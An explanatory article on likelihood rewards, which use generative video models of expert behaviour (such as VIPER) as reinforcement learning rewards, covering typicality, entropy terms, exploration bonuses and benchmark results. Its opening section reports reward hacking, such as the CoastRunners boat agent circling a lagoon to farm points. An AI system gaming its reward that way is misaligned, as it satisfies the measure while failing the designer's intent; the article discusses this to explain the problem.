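# Likelihood rewards: using generative models of expert behaviour to specify tasks

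## What is a likelihood reward?

A likelihood reward sets a task for a reinforcement learning agent by example instead of by formula. A designer collects recordings of an expert doing the task and fits a generative model to them. At every step, the agent receives a higher reward the more probable its behaviour is under that model.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm or a program playing a video game, learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, picks an action, and receives the next observation. Its rule for picking actions is called the policy. The reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total over a run. A trajectory is the sequence of observations in one run, together with the actions if they were recorded.

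A person usually writes the reward function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calls this step crucial because an agent can maximise the reward it is given and still not do what the user wanted.

### The trouble with writing rewards by hand

The reward for a board game is easy to write as one point for a win and nothing otherwise. Many physical tasks have no such formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions the question of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Almost anyone can demonstrate the right grip, but hardly anyone could express it as a number for each step. A common workaround is to reward something easy to measure that usually accompanies success, but a robot can sometimes earn that reward without completing the task.

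The best-known case, reported in Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score and a good race would go together. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Raising the measured reward without doing what the designer intended is usually called reward exploitation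 or reward hacking.

Designing the boat's points differently would have helped somewhat. DeepMind (2020) later described them as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal as well as for the goal itself. Murphy's example is a soccer player that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. A theorem shows how to avoid such loops. If the bonus for each move equals the change in some fixed measure of progress (the new value, suitably discounted, minus the old one), the bonus doesn't change the best policy. Roughly speaking, a circular route ends where it began, so its gains and losses cancel. But this only helps if the reward for the goal is right, and writing that reward was the hard part in the wet cup example.

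Clark and Amodei's first suggestion was to learn from demonstrations. Nearly everyone would try to complete the racecourse, so an agent that imitated them would do the same. A likelihood reward is one way to learn from demonstrations.

### From a model of the expert to a reward

A generative model assigns probabilities to data, produces new examples like the data, or both. A language model, for example, takes the beginning of a sentence and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A video prediction model does the same with frames. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recordings in the training set as probable as possible. If those recordings show an expert, the model learns to assign high probability to whatever tends to happen next when the expert is in control.

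Call the frames of a video x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_T. The probability of the whole video is a product: the probability of the first frame, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Such products shrink very fast. A thousand frames at a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle:

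```
log p(x_1, ..., x_T) = sum over t from 1 to T of  log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t-1})
```

The vertical bar means "given", and nothing follows it when t = 1. The left-hand side is the log-likelihood of the video. We use natural logarithms throughout, so its unit is the nat. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. A frame at −0.1 nats had a probability of about 0.9 under the model, and a frame at −10 nats had a probability of about 0.00005.

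The basic likelihood reward is one term of this sum. Suppose the agent has seen frames x_1 to x_t, and its next action brings about frame x_{t+1}. Its reward for that action is

```
r_t = log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, ..., x_t)
```

Taking the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. It also means that these rewards add up over a run to the log-likelihood, under the model of the expert, of the agent's video after the first frame. Leaving out the first frame doesn't matter, because the agent did not choose it. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, so here it maximises that log-likelihood.

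The formula doesn't include the action, so the model needs only frames, both to learn from the expert and to score the agent. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) introduces VIPER, a method built on this reward. In VIPER, the model conditions on a context window of the last few frames instead of the full history.

Training then runs in a loop, with the model of the expert held fixed. The agent acts, the environment returns a new frame, and the model scores that frame given the preceding ones. The score goes into the agent's stored experience as the reward for that action. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from this experience.

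### Two runs compared

Take two runs that start from the same first frame and last for two more.

| | Second frame | Third frame | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | probability 0.5, reward −0.69 | probability 0.8, reward −0.22 | −0.92 |
| Run B | probability 0.5, reward −0.69 | probability 0.01, reward −4.61 | −5.30 |

The totals differ by 4.38 nats, all from the last step. Run A's third frame is 80 times as probable as run B's, and the natural logarithm of 80 is 4.38. It does not matter that both totals are negative, because the agent learns from comparing them. The learning algorithm makes the action that led to run A's third frame more frequent in that situation and the action that led to run B's less frequent. The agent can learn this without being told what the expert did there, because one of the two actions it tried produced a frame that looks more like what follows when the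 expert is in control.

Because the agent maximises the total reward, it can also learn to accept a low reward now for higher ones later. Suppose a different first action leads to a second frame whose probability is only 0.1, and the agent can then reach a third frame whose probability is 0.8. The total reward is −2.53. If the more probable second frame led only to run B's ending, the agent would do better to take the less probable one, although its immediate reward is lower (−2.30 against −0.69).

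Real frames are far less probable than these. Escontrela and colleagues compress each small image into 64 or 256 discrete codes and have the model predict the codes one after another, much as a language model predicts words. The reward for one frame is therefore itself a sum of many logarithms. The comparison between runs works the same way.

### Why not copy the expert's actions?

Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a model to predict what the expert did from what the expert observed, then uses that model as the policy. It needs no reward and no practice. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call it foundational for large-scale robot control.

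Cloning also commonly uses likelihoods, but it trains the agent's policy to assign high probability to the expert's actions. A likelihood reward instead encourages the agent to reach observations that are probable under a model of the expert.

The most obvious obstacle to cloning is that it requires a record of the actions, which most video lacks. A film of somebody pouring tea, for example, does not record joint torques. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robot demonstrations, which have action labels but are expensive and tied to one machine, with human videos, which are available on a vastly larger scale but have no labels a robot could execute. One can train an inverse dynamics model to predict which action led from one frame to the next, and then clone the predicted actions, but the result depends heavily on how accurate the predictions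 are, as Escontrela and colleagues point out.

Even perfect labels would not be enough when the expert and learner have different bodies. Human motion does not map directly onto a robot's joints, and *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) adds that some of the demonstrator's movements may be difficult or impossible for the robot to reproduce. A reward on outcomes lets the robot use different movements to reach a similar-looking result. The difference in bodies still matters, though, because the model scores appearance, and a metal gripper looks different from a hand.

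Small errors can also compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic statement of this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered, the expected number of mistakes in a run of T steps can reach T²ε. This is because a single mistake can carry the learner into a situation that its training did not cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. There are T chances to make that first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 (Tε) if errors did not compound. Their algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retraining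 on the answers, so it requires an expert who is available during training.

Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss need not get worse as runs get longer, if the total reward of a run stays within a fixed range and the class of policies under consideration is not too complex and contains the expert's own. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clone worse.

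Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this kind of guarantee requires matching the expert more closely than is feasible when actions are continuous quantities such as forces. They construct problems with continuous actions in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though disturbances to the system die away by themselves. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can prevent this exponential growth, and so can sufficiently varied expert data.

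In Park and Levine's experiments on two simulated manipulation tasks, with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did not. Accumulating error may not fully explain this difference, even though a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make a mistake. Park and Levine also cite work by Lazzati and colleagues in which a policy that still chose an action at every step, but used an older observation, did as well as one that committed in advance.

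So accumulating error is a weaker reason to abandon cloning than it once seemed, at least where good recordings of actions exist. The lack of recorded actions is the stronger reason. Simchowitz and colleagues' result still matters for likelihood rewards, because it covers every method that learns from expert data alone. It doesn't apply to an agent with a likelihood reward, because the agent also practises. When the agent drifts off course during training, it gets low rewards and has a chance to learn the way back.

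### What the approach needs

The first requirement is expert data that resembles the agent's own situation. Escontrela and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that videos of experts in the agent's own environment are not readily available in the real world. Ordinary videos of people doing things are plentiful, but they are less similar to what a robot's camera records.

The model must also be able to assign a probability to a given piece of behaviour. Some generative models produce convincing video but cannot provide a usable probability for a given video, so the designer has to derive a substitute score from the model.

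Finally, the agent needs an environment to practise in. Without action labels, it has to learn which actions to take through repeated trial and error, whereas a clone can learn entirely from a stored dataset. This practice is easy in a simulator but slow or hazardous on a physical machine.

Even then, the agent is maximising a measure of its resemblance to the expert, with no term for whether the cup reached the table or the boat crossed the finish line. (Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries to infer the goal behind the expert's behaviour.) The designer hopes that an agent that resembles a successful expert closely enough will also succeed. This hope seems reasonable in CoastRunners, because a model fitted to recordings of human racers should assign very low probability to circling endlessly in a lagoon. But a boat that follows the racing line and stops just short of the finish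 could resemble those racers for nearly the whole run, and one that wins by a shortcut no human ever took would not resemble them.

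## Why does maximising likelihood not reproduce the expert?

An agent with a likelihood reward looks for the run that is most probable under the model of the expert. The expert's runs are usually far less probable than that one, so the agent can get more reward than the expert by behaving in a way the expert never does.

### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 1,000 tosses it lands heads about 600 times, and the count falls between 570 and 630 roughly 95 percent of the time. But the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, because heads is the more probable result of every toss.

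If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the log-likelihood of 1,000 heads in a row is 1,000 × ln 0.6, or −511 nats. Any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-likelihood of −673 nats, which makes it less probable by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰. Mixed sequences still turn up because there are so many of them: more than 10²⁹⁰ contain exactly 600 heads. The single all-heads sequence has a probability of about 10⁻²²². Yet an agent that could choose how each coin lands, and whose reward was the log-likelihood under a perfect model of the coin, would choose heads every time.

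Information theorists call the sequences that do turn up the typical set. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) uses the same coin and gives the formal definition. Let H be the entropy of one toss, meaning the average of −log p over its two outcomes, which is 0.673 nats here. A sequence of N tosses is typical, within a small tolerance ε, if

```
| -(1/N) log p(x_1, ..., x_N)  -  H |  <=  ε
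```

For large enough N, the typical set contains at least 1 − ε of the total probability. A sequence with 600 heads has a negative log-probability of 0.673 nats per toss, which is exactly H. The sequence of 1,000 heads has only 0.511 nats per toss, so it is too probable to be typical for any tolerance below 0.16.

The same thing happens with images. Escontrela and colleagues mention that the most probable image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background, although every training image contains a digit. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video world models, describes the continuous case. A standard Gaussian distribution in D dimensions has its highest density where every coordinate is zero, but almost all samples in high dimensions lie in a thin shell about √D from that point, or about 100 when D is 10,000.

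Rewarding the agent for a log-likelihood close to the typical value, instead of a high one, would still be too weak. The agent has to match the expert's whole distribution, and one number per run does not specify that distribution. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies a similar idea to recognising unfamiliar inputs, but *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out that the typical set contains many unrealistic sequences as well as the realistic ones. Under a fair coin, for example, every sequence of 1,000 flips has the same probability, so 1,000 heads in a row counts as typical.

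### What matching the expert requires

To reproduce the expert, the agent must produce the same videos with the same frequencies. Let p(x) be the probability of a video x under the model of the expert, and q(x) its probability when the agent is in control. The usual measure of how far q is from p is the KL divergence. It is the average, over videos that the agent produces, of the difference between the two log-probabilities:

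```
KL(q || p) = E_q[ log q(x) - log p(x) ]
           = E_q[ -log p(x) ] - H(q)

where H(q) = E_q[ -log q(x) ]
```

E_q stands for an average over the agent's videos, and H(q) is the entropy of its behaviour, large when its videos vary a lot and zero when they are all the same. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are equal. Making it as small as possible is the same as maximising

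```
E_q[ log p(x) ] + H(q)
```

The first term is the expected total of the likelihood reward, which omits the second term. Without that term, the agent can maximise its expected reward by producing only the most likely video, because the average E_q[log p(x)] is largest when all the weight falls on the video with the highest log p(x).

The coin example shows the effect of the second term. An agent that always shows heads gets −511 from the first term and 0 from the second, for a total of −511. An agent that shows heads at random 60 percent of the time gets −673 on average from the first term and +673 from the second, for an average total of 0, which is the best possible.

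Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, call the two aims evidence objectives and divergence objectives. They rearrange the formula to show that maximising the expected log-likelihood amounts to minimising KL(q || p) + H(q). So a pure likelihood reward pushes the agent towards the expert, but it also penalises variety. In their numerical illustration, the target distribution had two humps, centred on 1 and 4. Optimising for likelihood produced an extremely narrow spike at the taller hump, while optimising the divergence reproduced both humps almost exactly.

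The entropy of a whole video splits into a sum over its frames, just as the log-likelihood does. Each step's reward then becomes log p − log q, where p and q are both probabilities of the new frame given the earlier ones. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) uses the same difference for single states of the environment. It is positive for states the agent visits too rarely compared with the target and negative for those it visits too often. The reward therefore changes with the agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward. A changing reward is unavoidable if the agent is to copy a mixture of behaviours, because any fixed reward in a fully observed environment has at least one best policy that never randomises.

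### Drive or wait

Suppose an expert driver stops at a junction. She drives on with probability 0.8, which leads to one of 16 equally probable scenes, and waits with probability 0.2, which always leads to the same scene. A perfect model of her videos gives each driving scene a probability of 0.8/16 = 0.05, or −3.00 nats, and the waiting scene a probability of 0.2, or −1.61 nats.

An agent with a pure likelihood reward always waits, because waiting has a log-likelihood of −1.61 and each outcome of driving has a log-likelihood of −3.00. Driving scores lower, even though the expert drives four times as often as she waits, because what follows is hard to predict. Its probability is spread over 16 outcomes, and the agent can obtain only one of them at a time.

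Adding entropy to the objective fixes this in two stages. The first adds the entropy of each choice's outcomes, which is ln 16 = 2.77 nats for driving and zero for waiting. This raises the reward for driving to −0.22, which is ln 0.8, and leaves waiting at −1.61, which is ln 0.2. The agent now compares the probabilities of the expert's choices instead of those of scenes, and it always drives. Recovering the expert's mixture requires the second stage, which adds the entropy of the agent's own choice. The table gives the averages for three policies.

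| Policy | Likelihood reward | Outcome entropy | Choice entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Always drive | −3.00 | 2.77 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Drive 80%, wait 20% | −2.72 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The total is −KL(q || p), which reaches its maximum of zero only for the expert's own mixture. Under the likelihood reward alone, that mixture scores well below always waiting.

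Reproducing the expert requires both the choice entropy and the outcome entropy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already add a bonus for random actions, an approach known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but this supplies only the choice entropy. With a weight of one on that bonus, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to the exponential of its reward, which here is 0.05 for driving and 0.2 for waiting. The agent would therefore drive 20 percent of the time and wait 80 percent, the reverse of what the expert does. Lee and colleagues likewise explain that their method encourages variety in the states reached, whereas maximum-entropy methods encourage variety in actions.

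A designer may not want the agent to reproduce the full mixture. If the expert waited out of hesitation, the agent that always drives is arguably the better driver. Millidge and colleagues describe a similar pattern in people, called probability matching. When one option pays off 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the second about a tenth of the time, although always choosing the first would pay more. They suggest this habit could be worthwhile in changing environments because it keeps producing information. The case for including the outcome entropy is stronger, since without it the agent does what the expert does least.

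The agent may also be unable to match the expert exactly, for instance if its car is slower and some of the 16 scenes never occur. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) notes that the solution then depends on the choice of divergence. The KL divergence used here averages over the agent's videos. It heavily penalises an agent for doing things the expert almost never does, but only mildly for leaving out some of what she does. For example, always driving is penalised by only 0.22 nats.

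### Exploration bonuses as a substitute

Computing the entropy term directly would require log q, the log-probability of each new frame under the agent's own behaviour. That means fitting a second generative model to the agent's videos and updating it whenever the policy changes. Escontrela and colleagues take a cheaper route in VIPER and add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar or poorly predicted situations:

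```
r_t = log p(x_{t+1} | recent frames) + β × bonus_t
```

The number β sets the weight of the bonus. They use one of two existing bonuses, depending on the learning algorithm.

Random network distillation (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*) uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters and converts each observation into a list of numbers. The second trains on the agent's observations to predict the first network's output, and its squared error is the bonus. Networks predict better on inputs similar to those they trained on, so the error is large in new situations and shrinks in familiar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more images of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of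 that digit. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus and no other reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

At the junction, the bonus initially helps by favouring driving. An agent that drives and waits equally often sees each driving scene a sixteenth as often as the waiting scene, so the driving scenes stay unfamiliar for longer and earn a larger bonus. After enough visits, however, the error is close to zero for all 17 scenes, and the waiting scene again scores 1.39 nats higher than each driving scene. Real training may stop before then, but the result then depends on when it stops.

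Lee and colleagues make this criticism of prediction-error bonuses in general. They show that such methods come close to matching a uniform distribution over states when averaged over all the policies from training, but the final policy alone need not. Their own algorithm therefore keeps the earlier policies and picks one at random at the start of each run. The averaging matters because entropy depends on the agent's current behaviour, while the second network's error depends on everything the agent has ever done. If the agent often visited a scene in the past but has since abandoned it, log p − log q would reward going back, but random network distillation would give almost no reward.

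The size of the bonus is also a problem. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that bonuses are uneven across states at the start of training and become inconsistent again after the second network has trained for a long time. An entropy term would give the same reward to frames that occur equally often.

Plan2Explore, introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020), measures disagreement between predictions instead. The agent learns a world model, which predicts how its situation will change after each action. Several small networks also learn to predict a compressed version of the next image from the current situation and the action. They start from different random parameters and are trained on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ where data is scarce. The agent's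 bonus is the variance of these predictions. The agent can compute this bonus for imagined futures, so it can plan a route to places it expects to find unfamiliar, whereas a bonus for novelty already encountered comes only after the visit.

Sekar and colleagues derive this bonus as an approximation to information gain, the amount that the next observation is expected to reveal about the correct parameters of the predictor. In words, their formula is

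```
information gain = total uncertainty about the next observation
                 - uncertainty that would remain with the correct parameters
```

The part of the entropy that Plan2Explore subtracts is randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. At the junction, this part is the 2.77 nats that driving needs. Once the networks have seen enough driving, they all predict the average of the 16 scenes, so they no longer disagree and the bonus falls to zero, even though the next scene is as unpredictable as ever.

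The omission is deliberate. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next frame may watch a television showing static indefinitely, a problem that Burda and colleagues call the noisy TV. Their method avoids this by having the network predict a fixed function of an observation it is given, so the correct answer is never random. This is sensible for exploration, but to match an expert whose surroundings are unpredictable, the agent must get credit for that unpredictability. The two bonuses are also more similar than they look, since both measure a lack of data. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks under matching conditions, the expected squared error in random network distillation equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions.

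### What happens when the bonus changes

Three research groups have varied the weight of the bonus while training agents with video models. Escontrela and colleagues varied the weight (β) of the Plan2Explore bonus on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent controls simple simulated bodies. With no bonus (β = 0), the agent's behaviour collapsed. Performance improved as they raised the weight, and equal weighting (β = 1) did better than no bonus.

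Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, got a less uniform result with XIPER, which extends VIPER to agents that look different from the expert. They tested several weights for the Plan2Explore bonus on three Control Suite tasks in which the agent was a different colour from the expert. Removing the bonus improved performance on some tasks and made it much worse on others, including Cheetah-run, where a two-legged body has to run. A weight of 1 gave the most consistent performance, and they used it in all their other experiments.

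*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) weighted the bonus from random network distillation by α and the reward from its video model by 1 − α. On two tasks with a simulated robot hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, α near 0.95 worked best. Success rates dropped sharply towards either extreme, so neither the bonus nor the video model was enough alone. For a third task, turning a pen within the hand, the paper set α to 0 because a large bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen. The bonus rewards unfamiliar states, such as a dropped pen, whether or not the expert would ever reach them.

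The 0.95 is not comparable with VIPER's equal weighting. Huang and colleagues' main reward measures how narrow the video model's predictions are instead of the likelihood of what happened, and they rescale it using its mean and spread on expert videos. Their agents also receive a reward for completing the task. In the KL derivation, the entropy term has a weight of exactly 1 because both terms are in nats. Squared errors and variances are not in nats, so there is no particular reason to choose β = 1 for these bonuses, and the best value depends on the sizes of the reward and the bonus. This is why Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its totals. Huang and colleagues suspect that VIPER's log-likelihoods vary so much in size that they can make the bonus negligible. VIPER did better when they standardised the log-likelihoods, especially at pushing a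 coffee mug and turning the pen.

These experiments are good evidence that a bonus often helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by supplying the missing entropy, because all three measure success at the task, not how closely the agent's mixture of behaviours matches the expert's. Escontrela and colleagues also give a second reason for the bonus: an agent that gets a reward at every step can settle early on mediocre behaviour and stop exploring. A bonus that fades with experience could prevent that. This explanation seems the more likely one in the Control Suite, where only the starting position is random, so there is little outcome entropy to restore. Where outcomes are random, the bonus may not be enough. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that if the environment is random or the demonstrator is erratic, an agent trained with VIPER may come to prefer states in which the video model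 is least uncertain, as the agent that always waits at the junction does.

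## How well do video prediction rewards replace hand-written ones?

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 simulated tasks that already have reward functions, so they could compare agents that learned from expert videos with agents that learned from the true reward. VIPER's agents did slightly worse on one group of tasks and better on another. However, most of the experts in the videos had learned from the true rewards, and the rest had used information that a camera does not record.

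### How VIPER computes its reward

VIPER builds its reward before the agent starts learning, by training two networks one after the other. The first is a VQ-GAN, which compresses an image into a small grid of codes. Its encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called the codebook. The code is that entry's position in the list. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the codes. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt image. It also uses another network, trained to tell the two apart, to push the decoder towards sharp pictures. The images are 64 by 64 pixels. The visually simple images from the DeepMind Control Suite become an 8 by 8 grid of codes, while those from Atari games and from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, become a 16 by 16 grid.

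The second network is VideoGPT, a transformer of the kind used in language models. It learns to predict the codes of the expert videos row by row and frame by frame. For Control and Atari, one model covers every task in the suite and is given a label identifying the task.

Both networks then stay frozen while the agent practises. The encoder converts each new frame to codes z_1 to z_n, where n is 64 or 256, and the reward is the sum of their log-probabilities:

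```
r_t = sum over i from 1 to n of  log p(z_i | z_1, ..., z_{i-1}, codes of recent frames)
```

If the model gives each of 64 codes a probability of 0.9, the reward for the frame is 64 × ln 0.9, or −6.7 nats. If one code instead has a probability of 0.001, the reward drops to −13.5. One unexpected patch of the image, such as a leg in the wrong place, can therefore lower the reward as much as the small uncertainties in the rest of the frame combined.

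Escontrela and colleagues add the exploration bonus to this reward and train the policy with either DreamerV3 or DrQ. DreamerV3 learns a world model from the agent's experience and trains the policy mostly on runs that this model generates. DrQ trains directly on stored images, which it shifts at random by a few pixels so that the policy does not depend on exact positions.

### Why score codes instead of pixels?

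A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Predicting them one at a time would be slow, and most of the resulting likelihood would concern details of shading that have nothing to do with the task. Scoring the codes avoids both problems, and it has a simple relationship to scoring the pixels. If x is an image and z its codes, then

```
log p(x) = log p(z) + log p(x | z)
```

This is exact, because the encoder always gives the same codes for the same image. The first term is the log-probability of the whole group of images that compress to z. The second is the log-probability of this particular image within that group. VIPER uses only the first term. Two frames that differ only in faint noise on the floor will usually have the same codes, so they get the same reward if the preceding codes also match.

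The substitution works as long as the compression keeps whatever matters for the task. In an 8 by 8 grid, each code represents a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels, and a very small object may not change the code at all. If the codes are the same whether or not a peg is in its hole, the agent gets no extra reward for inserting it. A finer grid reduces this risk, but each reward then takes more computation.

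### The results on 28 tasks

| Suite | Tasks | Expert videos per task | Who the experts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 15 | 50 | Agents trained on the task reward |
| Atari | 7 | 100 | Agents trained on the game score |
| RLBench | 6 | 100 | A motion planner with access to the full state |

The main comparison is with an agent that uses the same learning algorithm but receives the true task reward. On Control, VIPER scored slightly below this agent. This is expected because the Control rewards are mostly informative at every step and also determine both agents' scores. The reward-trained agent therefore optimises the score directly, while VIPER's agent optimises its resemblance to experts who scored well, which gives it no incentive to surpass them.

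On RLBench, VIPER outperformed the agent trained on the benchmark's own reward. RLBench gives a reward only for completing the task. If an untrained arm completes a task by luck once in 10,000 runs, an agent trained on that reward will typically go through thousands of runs without learning which of its movements helped. VIPER's agent gets a different reward for each frame, so it can learn to reach towards the object long before it first completes the task.

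This second result is limited evidence that video can replace reward engineering, because VIPER's agent had the equivalent of 100 demonstrations per task and the agent trained on the sparse reward had none. Beating a sparse reward shows that the videos contain useful guidance, but a competent engineer might have supplied that guidance too. A better test would compare video rewards with a reward that an expert had written to guide the arm at every step. Such rewards exist for Meta-World, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) compares a newer video-based method with both Meta-World's success signal and its expert-designed dense reward.

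Escontrela and colleagues also found that VIPER did better overall than Adversarial Motion Priors, a method that trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about adversarial methods in 2026, in a harder setting where the agent looked different from the expert. They rebuilt two adversarial baselines on DreamerV3 so that a weaker learning algorithm could not explain the difference, but both still learned unstably and performed poorly.

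Yang and colleagues also compared their version of the likelihood reward directly with the true reward. On 100 runs of Cheetah-run by random and expert policies, the two rose and fell together, both step by step and over whole runs. This is encouraging, but an expert is easy to tell from a random policy. An agent spends most of its training somewhere between the two, where the reward has to distinguish runs that differ only slightly in skill.

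### The choice of video model and its cost

Escontrela and colleagues also tried VIPER with two other predictors in place of VideoGPT, MaskGIT and BYOL. MaskGIT hides some of the codes and predicts many of them at once. This is fast, but codes predicted together cannot depend on one another. BYOL predicts a compressed description of the next frame instead of computing a likelihood, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the prediction error. VideoGPT gave the best results overall, plausibly because it models how the parts of a frame depend on each other, such as which lower-leg positions go with which thigh positions.

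Scoring a frame takes much less computation than generating one, because the transformer receives the real codes and returns all their probabilities in a single pass, a technique called teacher forcing. It still takes much more than a hand-written reward, which may need only a few subtractions. A window of 16 frames contains 1,024 codes at 64 per frame and 4,096 at 256 per frame. In a standard transformer, where every code can attend to every earlier one, four times as many codes require about 16 times as many comparisons.

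The video model has to score each collected frame only once, because the agent stores the reward with the frame. DreamerV3 also learns to predict the reward, so the video model doesn't have to score imagined runs. But Yang and colleagues trained most of their agents for 10 million steps in the environment, and the frozen video model has to score all of that experience.

### What does the designer save?

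Hand-written rewards usually depend on the state, meaning the exact positions, angles and speeds that a simulator keeps internally. A reward for placing a bowl on a plate, for example, might use the distance between the two, which takes one line of code in a simulator but requires a tracking system on a real robot. VIPER's clearest advantage is that it needs only the camera image. But some tasks depend on things a camera does not show; for example, video of somebody holding a wet cup records little of how hard they are gripping it.

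RLBench also shows that a signal at every step is an advantage. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that graded rewards help when a learned model supplies them. It trained vision-language models, which take images and text together, to score simulated manipulation videos. Policies trained on learned scores for partial progress did almost as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on learned success-or-failure labels did considerably worse. A likelihood reward is also graded, but it measures how expected the latest frame is, which need not increase as the task nears completion.

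One model can serve many tasks, but the designer still has to specify each one. A single set of network parameters covers all 15 Control tasks, using 50 expert videos per task and a label to tell the tasks apart. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) likewise complain that most methods that infer rewards from demonstrations need new demonstrations for each new task. Sharing the model saves computation and storage, and perhaps some training data if the tasks look alike.

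Some tuning also remains. The designer no longer has to balance a bonus for speed against a penalty for falling, but must still balance the likelihood against the exploration bonus. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained VIPER as a baseline on Meta-World and on ManiSkill, another manipulation benchmark. It combined every learned reward with the benchmark's own success signal and an exploration bonus from random network distillation, and it set the weights of the learned reward and the bonus separately for each task. Two weights are easier to choose than a whole formula, but choosing them well for a new task requires some way of telling which choice worked. In these experiments, the true reward was available for that.

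VIPER does remove the need to put the desired behaviour into a formula, which is a considerable advantage over current practice. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent considered the results suboptimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which cites these figures, proposes having a language model do the trial and error instead.

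### The experts had the true reward

For Control and Atari, Escontrela and colleagues first trained reinforcement learning agents on the true rewards until they stopped improving. They then recorded 1,000 runs of each trained agent and kept the best 50 for Control or the best 100 for Atari. They therefore used the true reward both to train the agents and to select their best runs. For RLBench, the motion planner had access to the exact state of the scene, including the location of every object.

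On Control and Atari, the procedure therefore uses a reward function to train an expert, videos of the expert to train a model, and the model to provide a new reward. The final agent recovers most of what the expert could do. This is a meaningful test of the later steps, since the videos contain neither actions nor scores and any of those steps could have lost information about the task. Evidently enough of it survived. The researchers also needed a true reward to score the final agent objectively.

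But the experiment doesn't test the tasks that motivate the method, those for which nobody can write a reward. The experts for such tasks would usually be people, whose bodies and surroundings differ from the learner's. People also hesitate and take different routes to the same result, whereas a trained agent moves consistently. Each of these differences either spreads the model's probability over more possibilities or lowers the probability it assigns to the learner's own frames. The method will therefore probably work less well with human videos than it did with agent-made ones.

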